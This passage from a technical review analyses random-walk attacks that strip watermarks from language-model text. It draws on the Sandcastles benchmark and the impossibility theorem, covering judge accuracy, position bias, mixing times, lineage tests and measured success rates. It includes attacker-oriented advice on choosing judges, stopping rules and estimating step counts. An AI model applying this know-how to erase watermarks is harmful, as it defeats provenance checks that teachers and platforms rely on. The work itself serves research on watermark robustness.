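In this case the two figures happen to agree. If the published F1 is an average over the preserved and degraded classes, weighted by their size, only one set of counts fits the best judge's scores. The judge approved 102 texts, of which 76 were preserved, and blocked 137, of which 109 were degraded. It was therefore right on 185 of 239 texts (77.4%), an error rate of about 23%, which is slightly higher than the "nearly one in five" that Harel-Canada and colleagues give.

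The same arithmetic explains the strange result for Skywork. Its precision and F1 are exactly those of a judge that approves all 239 texts.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that a high RewardBench score does not predict success at this task, and the three reward models with the highest scores, out of six, came last. But RewardBench only compares the scores of two answers, while an attacker also needs a cutoff. Skywork may therefore have failed because of its cutoff rather than its ranking of texts.

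*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for caution about such rankings. On its harder test, which asks a model to pick the one right answer from four, the same three models score between 75 and 77. Part of the drop occurs because guessing now succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. Scores on the new test correlate well with how useful a model is for choosing the best of several answers, but the best reward model for training a chatbot depended on the chatbot. One part of the test, close to what an attacker needs, checks that a model gives similar scores to equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" for a color of the rainbow. The three models score between 82 and 86 on that part, but two versions of an essay are much harder to compare than two colors.

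### Wrong approvals and wrong blocks

A judge can err by approving a damaging edit or blocking a harmless one. By the counts above, the best judge approved 26 of the 135 degraded texts (19%) and blocked 28 of the 104 preserved ones (27%).

A patient attacker should care more about the judge's precision than its F1, because a wrong approval lowers the quality of the text, while a wrong block usually just means another try. The untuned Llama judge that was told about the edit had the highest precision in the benchmark, 84.6%, although its F1 was only 66.9. Wrong blocks become serious if the judge always blocks the same kind of change, because the walk may then get stuck in a small group of similar texts, all of which may carry the watermark.

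Precision also depends on what share of the proposed edits are harmless. With the error rates of the best judge here, about 97% of approved edits will be harmless if nine in ten proposed edits are, but only about 30% will be if one in ten is. An attacker can therefore make up for a mediocre judge by using a source that proposes a smaller share of harmful edits.

### Position bias

A model that compares two texts may favor the first or the second regardless of their content. If it favors the second and the attacker always puts the edited text second, it will approve too many edits. Harel-Canada and colleagues noticed this position bias in early trials with Llama, and many of their judges compare each pair of texts twice, once in each order. Approving an edit only if it passes both times is cautious, but it also blocks more good edits.

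The size of the bias varies greatly between models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the win rate of the text shown first was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen 3 8B also almost always repeated its own verdicts, so asking again with the texts in the same order would not expose the bias.

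*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often LLM judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of two pieces of creative writing was swapped. The rate was 79% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 46% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Kimi-K2.6. An attacker can avoid most of this problem by choosing a more consistent model and querying it with both orders, but this doubles the number of queries.

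### Do errors compound?

Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that mistakes accumulate over a long attack. Suppose a quarter of approved edits were harmful, about the rate that the best judge's precision suggests. If the errors were independent and no later edit repaired the damage, the chance that ten approved edits were all sound would be 0.75^10, or about 5.6%.

The benchmark does not measure that per-step rate. People compared the edited text with the original after 1, 10 or 20 edits, so a "degraded" label after the 20th edit covers the combined effect of all 20. The precision figure pools the three stages and gives the chance that an approved text is worse than the original, rather than the chance that the latest edit made it worse.

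The judge's errors aren't independent across steps. A judge that compares each new version with the original can catch damage at step 12 that it missed at step 11, and a later edit may replace a bad sentence. But a judge with a blind spot will miss the same kind of damage every time.

A longer experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues better shows the overall effect. They ran 150-step attacks that rewrote one sentence at a time, guided either by InternLM or by the fine-tuned Llama judge that is given a list of the changes. People judged that quality was preserved in 47.8% of the texts with InternLM and 40.0% with Llama. InternLM had the lower F1 on the benchmark, but the benchmark stops at 20 edits. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that after more edits the list became too long for Llama to use. They estimate an 85% probability that InternLM is the better judge, and used it in their main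 attacks.

In those main attacks, InternLM approved about 74% of sentence edits, so a 150-step walk would contain roughly 110 approved edits. If a quarter of them had each done independent and lasting harm, almost no text would have kept its original quality. But 47.8% did, which corresponds to harm from about 0.7% of approved edits. Errors therefore compound far more slowly than the simple calculation implies. Still, more than half of the final texts were worse than the originals, so a count of removed watermarks should come with human review of quality.

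### Why might language models judge badly?

Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that for language models, checking text may be harder than producing it. Training a model to predict the next word rewards fluency more than accuracy or logic. The training text is also mostly finished work, with few drafts that have flaws such as plot contradictions marked, so models get little training in connecting a flaw with its cause. They may then judge quality by surface features, such as complicated sentences that look professional.

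These explanations were not tested separately. Fine-tuning on 556 human comparisons raised Llama's F1 from 70.9 to 76.9 when it was shown the changes. This fits the idea that models lack practice, and suggests that some of the weakness is easy to train away.

For answers that are objectively right or wrong, newer models have largely overcome the problem. Norman and colleagues tested models on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs labeled for correctness. GPT-4o, the base of the best Sandcastles judge, picked the right answer 66.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%, even with Gemini's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Next-word training has therefore not kept these models from checking such answers well.

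Agreement with human preferences has improved much less. On MT-Bench, a set of expert comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-4o matched the experts 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, leaving out pairs that the experts called ties. Norman and colleagues prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

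By this measure GPT-4o scores 0.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two measures to chance. But with three possible verdicts and p_e at about one third, 84.9% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The percentages leave out ties, so poor handling of ties probably explains much of the remaining gap. That would matter to an attacker, because 341 of the 354 preserved texts in Sandcastles were ties.

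Longer texts and matters of taste are harder still to judge. Chen and colleagues tested eight judges on reports, reviews and stories that averaged more than 9,000 tokens, and the judges agreed with expert verdicts only 56% of the time on average. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but addressed that question in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe this kind of reliance on surface features. When judges checked the results of long chains of reasoning, having a reference answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. An attacker always has the original text to compare with, which may help in a similar way.

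*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, tested language models on pairs of creative texts that were similar in grammar, factual accuracy and length, but that people rated differently for creativity and style. General-purpose models chose the text people rated higher 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. *LitBench* (2025) reports more encouraging results for creative writing, with the strongest ready-made judges coming close to specially trained ones. But it measures quality by Reddit votes, and its pairs may differ in more obvious ways.

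Model judges may also overrate machine-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by humans and by language models about equally on most of 11 aspects of creativity, while a model judge systematically favored the machine-written ones. On some aspects it gave every machine-written story the same score. Every text in a watermark attack is machine-written, so a judge like this might give the original and a duller version the same score.

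Harel-Canada and colleagues named cheap reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as a possible remedy. The evidence since then is mixed:

- In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned first were more accurate and less biased than models that answered at once.
- In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which compares small open models, the possible gain shrank as the models grew.
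- *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, reports larger gains on checkable reasoning than on open-ended answers.
- Chen and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing from 61% to 64% but lowered its average over all tasks from 58% to 53%.
- In *Beyond Correctness*, one reward model that reasons before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Two others of the same type reached only 56.8% and 62.5%, and general-purpose reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones.

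An attacker can therefore probably find a judge that detects when an edit introduces a factual or logical mistake, but it is harder to find one that detects when an essay has become dull. Dullness may matter more to a student, who could lose marks for it, than to a propagandist.

### What a noisy judge does to the theorem

An attacker with an imperfect judge can aim for the looser definition of success, which lets quality fall by a small amount γ:

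Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) − γ

Zhang and colleagues don't work out how good a judge has to be to meet the looser definition, but a simple case is easy to derive. Suppose the judge's score is always within η of the true quality, and the attacker keeps only texts that score at least as high as the original. In the worst case, the judge scores the original η too low and the final text η too high, so the true quality falls by at most 2η. The looser definition then holds with γ = 2η.

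The bound doesn't grow with the length of the walk, because the attacker compares every version with the original. If η is 0.05, the loss in quality is at most 0.1 after ten steps or a million. An attacker who compared each version only with the previous one could lose 0.1 at every step, so quality could fall from the top of the scale to the bottom in ten steps.

The watermark still disappears under a noisy judge if the graph of texts the judge approves meets the theorem's conditions. A judge that wrongly rejects edits can break those conditions by splitting the graph into disconnected pieces or leaving some text with no acceptable edits. The judge's scores must also be independent of the secret key. An attacker who uses the watermarked model as the judge can't be sure of this, because the watermark biases the model's word choices and could change its answer when "yes" and "no" are almost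 equally likely. Using an unwatermarked open model as the judge avoids this problem.

Real judges have no fixed limit on their error. They are roughly right about most texts but badly wrong about a few, and a long random walk may end up among those few. Suppose there are 1,000 bad texts for every good one, and the judge approves all the good texts and 1% of the bad ones. It judges about 99% of all texts correctly, but it approves ten bad texts for each good one. If a fully mixed walk is equally likely to end at any approved text, it will end at a bad one about 91% of the time.

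Attackers who search for high scores run into this problem sooner. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against a judge that doesn't reason earned rising scores from it, while their scores from a more trusted judge began to fall. Models trained against judges that reason did better with the trusted judge. A random walk is less likely to exploit the judge's errors, because it only has to stay above the quality threshold and doesn't seek out the texts the judge overrates most. It can still drift into those texts if they are common enough. This risk grows as the walk gets further from the original, and Harel-Canada and colleagues have no human labels between the 20th edit and the end of an attack.

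## Does the walk forget where it started, and does it need to?

A good judge can keep the walk among good answers, but the theorem also assumes that after enough steps the text no longer depends on the marked output it started from. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by asking language models to trace edited texts back to their originals, and the models succeeded every time, even after hundreds of edits. This is strong evidence against the assumption for attacks of this length, but much weaker evidence that the watermark survives, because a text can keep many traces of its origin without keeping the ones a detector measures.

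### How quickly a walk forgets

For a reversible walk, g is the fraction of the starting point's slowest-fading effect that remains after each step. The spectral gap is 1 − g, so a larger gap means that the effect of the starting point fades faster.

For example, suppose each step redraws one randomly chosen word out of 200, and the words don't affect one another. The gap is then 1/200. A surplus of green words shrinks by 0.5% per step and halves in about 138 steps.

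Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026), in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, study repeated paraphrasing as a way to make machine text resemble a particular person's writing. They show that if a text has n independent positions and the judge accepts each change with probability τ, the gap is τ/n. After k attempts, the walk's distance from its stationary distribution is at most

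n · e^(−τk/n)

A judge that accepts half as many changes therefore doubles the length of the walk.

If the graph has a bottleneck, such as a rarely crossed divide between two families of essays, the text can show which side it started on for a long time. The walk may change the words many times within one family before it crosses, which is why Ponde and colleagues warn that a connected graph doesn't guarantee fast mixing.

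Words in real prose do affect one another. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, study a walk much like a word-by-word attack: hide a random word, let a small model such as BERT guess it from the rest, and repeat. For each position, they add up how far a change to each of the other words could shift the model's probabilities there. If the largest such total, α, is below 1, the walk comes within ε of its stationary distribution in at most

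n/(1 − α) · (ln n + ln(1/ε))

steps. For 200 words, with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,000 steps.

Ordinary prose doesn't meet this condition. On a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimate that α for BERT falls below 1 only at a temperature above 10. (Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities, and BERT writes coherent text only at about 1.) They also prove that if the model strongly prefers each word given its neighbors, the time to escape grows exponentially with the strength of that preference. Theory alone therefore allows both fast and impractically slow walks.

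### Does a watermark guarantee room to move?

Zhang and colleagues argue that any prompt whose answers can be watermarked has enough good answers for a random walk to move among. To keep false positives rare, each key can mark only a small share of the good answers, so there must be many good answers in total. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, there must be at least about 33,000 possible answers for a typical key to mark even one. They picture the marked answer as surrounded by other good answers, which the attacker reaches by accumulating small changes.

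The attacker could choose replacement words at random, but this would be very slow. If ten words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 fit a gap, only one try in 5,000 succeeds. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) likewise predicts that a naive random walk over word sequences would have almost no accepted moves. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small language model to fill gaps with plausible words.

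The weak point in the argument is that the good answers, however many there are, may not all be connected. A language model writes from left to right, and it may settle on a plot in the first sentence, before there is any other text to conflict with it. The attacker starts from a finished text, in which every later sentence depends on that plot, so the attacker may be unable to move step by step from one story to another even if the model could have written either.

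Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate this with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*, both excellent answers to a request for a story. To turn one into the other by small edits, the attacker would have to pass through texts that mix the two, with hobbits in one scene and starships in the next. A strict judge would reject most of these, so the good stories may form islands, with the walk stuck on the one where it starts. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that human writers also pass through many bad states, such as half-typed words and unfinished sentences, on the way to a good text.

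### Larger edits and temporary dips

They suggest two repairs. One is to let quality dip for a while so that the walk can cross between islands. The attacker would walk among all texts above a lower quality bar and stop at one that also clears the higher bar. If both bars are fixed before the provider draws the key, this doesn't increase the chance of detection, since the detector flags any given text with probability at most ε_pos. But the walk takes longer. If one in 1,000 texts above the lower bar also clears the higher one, a well-mixed walk has to visit roughly 1,000 texts to find one.

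The other repair is to make larger edits that change everything affected at once. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023), an early example from work on controlled writing, used a language model to rewrite the whole sentence instead of replacing one token, which allowed coordinated changes. But the model had a strong tendency to return the sentence unchanged, and this slowed the mixing.

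Zhang and colleagues propose following each small edit with a "harmonization" step, in which the target model rewrites words elsewhere to match. An attacker who has only the watermarked version of that model would risk reintroducing the watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues built a similar editor with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model without a watermark. Their editor paraphrases one sentence and then adjusts the rest of the document for consistency.

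They compared this with six other kinds of edit, on texts that averaged about 650 words, with InternLM as the judge.

| Kind of edit | Steps allowed | Words changed per step | Edits approved | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random word | 1,000 | 1.8 | 80% | 0.10 |
| One word, chosen where many would fit | 1,000 | 1.1 | 82% | 0.28 |
| Six tokens in a row | 250 | 8.7 | 67% | 0.77 |
| One sentence | 150 | 31.3 | 74% | 0.94 |
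| One sentence, then the rest adjusted | 100 | 105.2 | 54% | 34.78 |
| Whole document written again | 100 | 138.2 | 42% | 29.61 |
| Many passages paraphrased together | 100 | 216.0 | 36% | 213.12 |

The trade-off that Harel-Canada and colleagues stress, between the size of an edit and its chance of passing, looks fairly mild in their figures. Between the first row and the last, the number of words changed rises 120-fold, while the approval rate falls by a little more than half. Sentence edits pass more often than six-token edits, probably because a model given the whole sentence can keep it grammatical.

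Computing time is a bigger obstacle. If the judge rejects nothing, sentence edits change about 33 words per second, single-word edits 18, and the slowest document paraphraser only one. A hundred steps with that paraphraser take almost six hours. With either of the two largest kinds of edit, the judge also rejected every proposal for about 12% of the prompts, so the walk never moved in those cases.

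### The lineage test

Nobody can compute the spectral gap for a graph of essays, so Harel-Canada and colleagues looked for its effects. They took two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and ran the walk from one of them. At intervals they showed Llama-3.1-70B the current text, A and B, and asked which of the two answers the current text came from.

If the walks from A and B had both come within 0.01 of the same stationary distribution, no judge could answer correctly more than 51% of the time. If a judge is almost always right, however it reaches its answers, the two distributions barely overlap, so at least one of the walks is still far from stationary.

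Harel-Canada and colleagues made the test hard to pass by luck. The judge saw each text twice, with A and B swapped the second time, and had to be right both times. A single failure along the walk meant failing the whole test. When Llama failed, they gave the case to GPT-4o, and then to o3-mini-high, a model that reasons before answering.

They ran 4,555 tests across all seven kinds of edit. Llama failed 53, of which 38 involved sentence edits and 12 involved six-token edits. GPT-4o failed 4 of those 53, and o3-mini-high got the last 4 right. Whenever a judge failed, it had given one right answer and one wrong one, which suggests that it favored a position and couldn't tell the texts apart well enough to overcome that bias.

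They then made the task harder by using only sentence edits, raising the number of steps from 150 to 500, and keeping only the most detailed prompts, so that A and B would be very similar. Llama now failed 13 of 54 tests and GPT-4o failed 3 of those 13, but o3-mini-high again traced every text. With so few tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the more similar starting texts.

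In one example, GPT-4o failed to match an essay on space exploration to its original after 108 sentence edits. The edits had reworded almost every sentence but kept the points in much the same order, and a passage near the end still described NASA's Artemis program and the search for helium-3 on the Moon. The other candidate mentioned Artemis only as an example of international cooperation. Harel-Canada and colleagues remark that a human would find this case trivial.

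### What the judges were tracing

The space essay suggests that the sentence walk loses the original wording much faster than the original content. The formula from Ponde and colleagues gives a rough check, assuming that a text is 30 sentences and that each accepted edit draws a fresh version of one sentence, independent of the old one. At an approval rate of 74%, the walk would be within about 0.0001 of its stationary distribution after 500 steps. By that standard, the walks in the harder experiment had ample time to mix.

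But in the model behind this formula, every version of a sentence expresses the same content, and the order of the sentences never changes. The walk can mix perfectly, and every text it reaches will still have the same points in the same order. A judge could trace such a text to the original after any number of steps, so the lineage test can't distinguish a walk that has hardly moved from one that has kept only the original's points and their order.

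The choice of edits makes this problem worse. The sentence editor paraphrases, and the editor that rewrites the whole document aims to preserve its meaning, so an attacker who uses them should expect to keep the original's meaning however many steps the walk takes. The theorem permits edits that change the meaning as long as the text still answers the prompt well, but the experiment hardly tried such edits on anything larger than a few words.

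Harel-Canada and colleagues are right that their walks did not reach the stationary distribution the theorem relies on, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover attacks of this kind and length. But we can't infer from this whether the watermark is still there, because that depends on where its signal is.

### A text can lose its mark and remain traceable

Return to the 200-word text with 144 green words and a z-score of 6.2. Suppose each step redraws one random word, the new word is green half the time, and the judge accepts every change. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each position has its own fixed green list. After t steps, the expected share of words that the walk has never redrawn is 0.995^t, and the surplus of green words shrinks in the same proportion:

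z(t) ≈ 6.2 × 0.995^t

| Steps | Original words never redrawn | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.2 |
| 88 | 129 | 4.0 |
| 265 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 530 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1,060 | 1 | 0.0 |

After about 88 steps, the average score falls below 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, with almost two thirds of the original words still in place. After 265 steps, the average falls below 1.645, a much stricter threshold that also flags 5% of unmarked texts, and fewer than 1% of the altered texts would still score above 4. About 26% of the words are still untouched at that point, and anyone holding the original would recognize the text at once.

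Full mixing takes much longer. For the pattern of green and red alone, the usual estimate is ½ · n · ln n, or about 530 steps. By then the 14 untouched words add only about 7 color matches with the original to the 100 expected by chance, which is about one standard deviation. The words themselves stay traceable for longer, because a redrawn word rarely matches the original. It takes about 1,060 steps, or n · ln n, to leave one untouched word. The bound from Ponde and colleagues gives no information before that point and takes about 2,000 steps to reach 0.01.

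Real green-list watermarks are easier to erase than this calculation suggests. The list at each position depends on the word before it, so redrawing a word also re-randomizes whether the next word is green or red. The surplus then shrinks about twice as fast and reaches the two thresholds after about 44 and 132 steps. Rejected edits slow the erasure, so if the judge accepts 80% of changes, every step count rises by a quarter.

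Longer texts need more steps per word because their scores start higher. A 1,000-word text with the same share of green words starts at 13.9 and needs about 1,250 steps to fall below 4, or 1.25 steps per word, compared with 0.44 for the short text. At that point, about 29% of its words are still untouched. In general, the share of untouched words when a text escapes detection is the detector's threshold divided by the starting score.

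Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline when they attacked green-list text. The z-score, averaged over 12 examples, fell steadily during the walk, with no sign that it stayed high until some late point when the walk mixed.

### Marks that small edits never reach

The opposite case is a watermark in the plot. Suppose a story involves 20 two-way decisions, such as whether the heroine goes home or who betrays whom, and the key makes one option green in each. The marked model always chooses the green option, so its stories score z = (20 − 10)/(√20/2), or about 4.5. A story written without the key has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of scoring above 4.

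An attacker can reword every sentence of such a story a thousand times without changing the score. The walk may mix perfectly among all the ways to tell this story and never remove the watermark. Changing just two of the decisions would lower the score to 3.6, so the attacker doesn't have to turn *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*. But if the heroine dies in the second chapter instead of going home, every later scene with her has to change too, and an editor that works on one sentence at a time can't make those changes without first producing a story that contradicts itself.

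Islands by themselves don't save a watermark, however. Suppose the good answers form m islands, and the walk mixes fully within whichever one it starts on. If the attacker fixes the quality bar in advance, the union bound for ten quality grades carries over to islands. The chance that the detector flags at least one of m draws, one from each island, is at most

m · ε_pos

With 100 islands and a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the attacker's success probability falls by at most 0.3 percentage points. With only two islands, one for each of the two famous stories, it would fall by almost nothing. At this false positive rate, a provider needs tens of thousands of islands to hide a reliable mark in the choice of island. The plot scheme has 2^20, or about a million, so the bound gives no guarantee that the attack succeeds.

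The theorem's irreducibility condition is therefore stricter than the attack needs, though a provider who marks rich enough content could still exploit a failure of that condition. None of the three text schemes that Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked does this. Two of them, SIR and Adaptive, use the meaning of the preceding text when choosing which words to favor, but all three put the signal in the choice of words.

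### Would a longer walk escape?

Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources kept them from trying much longer walks. Sana and colleagues ran walks that were much longer relative to the length of the text. Their standard text had only 20 tokens, and many of their walks took 10,000 steps, or 500 redraws per token. By comparison, the single-word walks in the lineage test changed each word fewer than three times on average.

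One experiment started 50 walks on BERT from texts about health, sport, science, food or technology. A classifier's average scores for the original topics fell from between 0.63 and 0.85 at the start to between 0.04 and 0.20 after 10,000 steps. An even split among the nine possible topics would give 0.11. The texts had largely lost their original topics, which never happened in the lineage test.

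The walks also got stuck. In 30 walks at BERT's normal temperature, Sana and colleagues found 17 traps, passages that hardly changed for 671 steps on average. One walk spent 4,950 steps on a string of 15 periods. Another spent 650 steps on a sentence about the theme song of *Jesus Christ Superstar*. The team suspects that sentences stating specific facts make strong traps because each word almost determines the others.

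These walks had no judge, so they could pass through nonsense, and many did. A judge would keep a walk from reaching the string of periods, but it would also block the incoherent texts that a walk might pass through on its way from food to politics. The experiment shows that word-by-word editing can move a text off its original topic when quality doesn't matter. No one has yet tested whether it can do so while every intermediate text remains a good essay.

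Such a test would be slow but possible. Redrawing every word of a 650-word essay 500 times takes 325,000 single-word steps. At the speeds Harel-Canada and colleagues measured for their editor and judge, that would take about three and a half days per essay.

Sana and colleagues also found direct evidence that such walks aren't reversible. They took two positions in a text and two possible words for each, which gives four versions of the text, and compared the two routes from one version to the version with both words changed. In a reversible walk, both routes must give the same result. For BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, the results differed by a factor of about two on average. The eigenvalue formula for the mixing time therefore doesn't apply directly to an attack that uses these models to replace words.

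Larger edits have a different problem, which is that repeating them can lead to a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), language models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row. The results settled into a small set of recurring versions, and switching between prompts or models disturbed this only slightly. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model processes a text repeatedly, the results can either keep diverging or fall into cycles.

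A walk caught in such a cycle is far from the theorem's stationary distribution, but it may still erase a watermark in word choice. If an unwatermarked paraphraser keeps returning to the phrasing it tends to produce, that phrasing depends little on the secret key. The text still makes the same points as the original, so a watermark in the points themselves would survive.

### Knowing when to stop

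The attacker needs the final text to fall outside the set that the detector flags under the provider's key. Full mixing achieves this for every possible scheme, which is why a general theorem assumes it. Against a particular scheme, the walk only has to run until the features that scheme uses no longer depend on the starting text. This can happen much sooner, as the 200-word example shows.

It is hard to know when the walk has forgotten where it started. With public detection, the attacker can run the detector after each step and stop as soon as the watermark is gone. With secret detection, the attacker has to choose the number of steps in advance. Zhang and colleagues say that an upper bound on the mixing time is enough, but Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to calculate a useful one for real text.

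An attacker who knows what type of scheme the provider uses can better estimate how many steps to run. In the simple 200-word model, the worst starting point for the attacker is a text in which all 200 words are green, with a z-score of 14.1. From there, the average score falls below 1.645 after about 430 accepted redraws, so the attacker can run that many without knowing the key or the starting score. If the scheme is public and only its key is secret, the attacker can also rehearse by putting the same kind of watermark on an open model with a different key, attacking the output, and counting the steps it takes.

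An attacker who doesn't know how many steps the walk needs can only keep going, and the risk to the text's quality grows as the walk continues. The attacker also can't tell whether they have stopped too early, because marked and unmarked text look the same to anyone without the key.

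## How often does the walk remove a watermark in practice?

An attacker can stop long before the walk has mixed, so only experiments can show how often a walk of practical length succeeds. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their walk removed the watermark in every scheme they tried. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2025 that such walks fail about three-quarters of the time. Much of this gap comes from how each team defined success. When both teams used the same kind of edit on what appears to be the same scheme, the watermark weakened by almost the same amount.

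### The 2023 tests on text

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the first 20 tokens of a news article and had it write about 200 more. They tested three watermarking schemes. KGW is the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Unigram is a variant that keeps the same green list for the whole text, so changing one word doesn't affect whether the detector counts the next one as green. EXP instead leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys.

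At each step, T5 replaced a run of about six words, and a reward model, backed up by a grammar corrector or GPT-3.5, accepted or rejected the result. The walks could take up to 200 steps against KGW and 300 against the other two schemes. If too many edits failed in a row, the program undid its last accepted change and tried a different one, which the attack in the theorem doesn't do.

| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | Average p-value after | GPT-4 preference |
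|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | 0.187 | −0.088 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | 0.208 | −0.081 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | 0.312 | −0.068 |

The p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. For the last column, GPT-4, which had no part in these attacks, compared each attacked text with its original in both orders. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else, including a slight preference, as 0. A score of −0.088 therefore means strong preferences for the original were about 9 percentage points more common than strong preferences for the attacked text. A walk that made every text slightly worse would still have scored 0.

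T5 could not have produced texts of this quality alone, as the control experiment described earlier showed.

In one example, the prompt was the start of a story about Hakeem Butler, a college football player at a scouting event in Indianapolis, and the watermarked continuation had a z-score of 7.34. The score fell to 5.35 after five accepted edits, 4.59 after ten and 2.78 after fifteen, and GPT-4 rated the text equal to the original each time. In the original, Butler comes by bus from the middle of Iowa. After ten edits, he has driven from Iowa City down Interstate 35, which passes through neither Iowa City nor Indianapolis. After fifteen, he is quoted as saying that he always stands out, where the original quoted him denying that he was a benchwarmer. Llama had invented the original details too, so the edited version may answer the prompt just as well, but anyone who had checked the facts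 in the original would have to check them again in the edited version.

### What the 2023 averages leave out

The averages in the table cover only texts that Zhang and colleagues counted as successfully attacked. They show how far the score fell in those cases but not how many attacks failed, so they don't give a success rate.

The stopping rule also helped the attacker. The program scored every intermediate text with the detector and stopped at the first one that scored below 1.645, the threshold at which a detector flags 5% of unmarked texts. An attacker without the secret key can't do this. The score also fluctuates by chance during the walk, so stopping at the first low value tends to catch a temporary dip. For an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme, Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping once a set share of the words has changed, such as 70% in a text of about 500 tokens. They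 also recommend this rule for Unigram and EXP on long texts.

The published averages imply that some texts still scored above 1.645 after the walk. The KGW texts averaged 1.63, so if all of them had scored below 1.645, nearly all would have been just under that threshold, with p-values only slightly above 0.05. Their average p-value was 0.187, so the scores must have been widely spread, with some well above 1.645. The same reasoning applies to Unigram. If the KGW scores followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would have to be about 1.5. Roughly half the texts would then still score above 1.645, and about 6% would score above 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use.

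A weakened watermark can also still give away someone who uses the model repeatedly. Unmarked text has an average z-score of about 0, while these texts averaged 1.63. If a provider pools n independent texts of equal length from the same user, the expected combined score is

z = 1.63 × √n

Seven texts together give about 4.3, which exceeds the stricter threshold of 4. A student who submits an attacked essay every week may therefore be caught, even though a single essay may escape detection, if the school combines the evidence and the provider keeps the same key.

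Finally, Zhang and colleagues removed highly repetitive watermarked texts before the attack, because T5 tends to continue a repetitive pattern. They argue, reasonably, that better models won't produce such texts, but the results only cover attacks on texts without much repetition.

### The 2023 tests on images

The same team attacked two image watermarks. Invisible Watermark hides a message in a picture's frequencies, and Stable Signature retrains part of the image generator so that every picture it makes carries a signature. At each step, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion repainted a small random square, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between pictures scored the result. Each walk ran for 100 accepted steps.

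The average p-value rose from 0.000018 to 0.206 for Invisible Watermark and from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature. GPT-4's preference score was −0.138 for Invisible Watermark, a little worse than for text, and −0.088 for Stable Signature, about the same as for text. For Invisible Watermark, an automatic score of how well each picture matched its prompt barely changed, from 35.64 before the walk to 35.51 after.

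The Stable Signature result is weaker than it looks. Unmarked pictures should have an average p-value of about 0.5, so much of the signal survived if the average was only 0.059. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would probably still flag many of these pictures. Zhang and colleagues also call the image results preliminary because the editing model was not much weaker than the models under attack.

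### The 2025 test

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, for 500-word essays, news articles and stories. They wrote ten prompts of increasing detail for each type. The least detailed story prompt was "Write a 500-word story." The most detailed one gave the names of the two main characters, an American tourist and a barista, along with the city, the season and a Monet painting they both love. The model answered each prompt three times under each of three watermarking schemes, which gave 270 watermarked texts of about 650 words each.

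The team attacked the watermarking schemes KGW, SIR and Adaptive with the seven kinds of edit described earlier, using InternLM as the judge. SIR chooses its favored words based on the meaning of the preceding text, and Adaptive mainly marks positions where many words would fit.

An attack succeeded if the final text scored below

μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the detector's scores on unmarked text. If those scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of unmarked texts lie above this threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues applied the test at the end of each walk and also at the moment when the score was lowest. The second test describes an attacker who can run the detector after every step.

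On average, 26.1% of the walks were successful at the end, and 36.4% were successful at some point. The difference comes from walks that got below the threshold and then drifted back above it.

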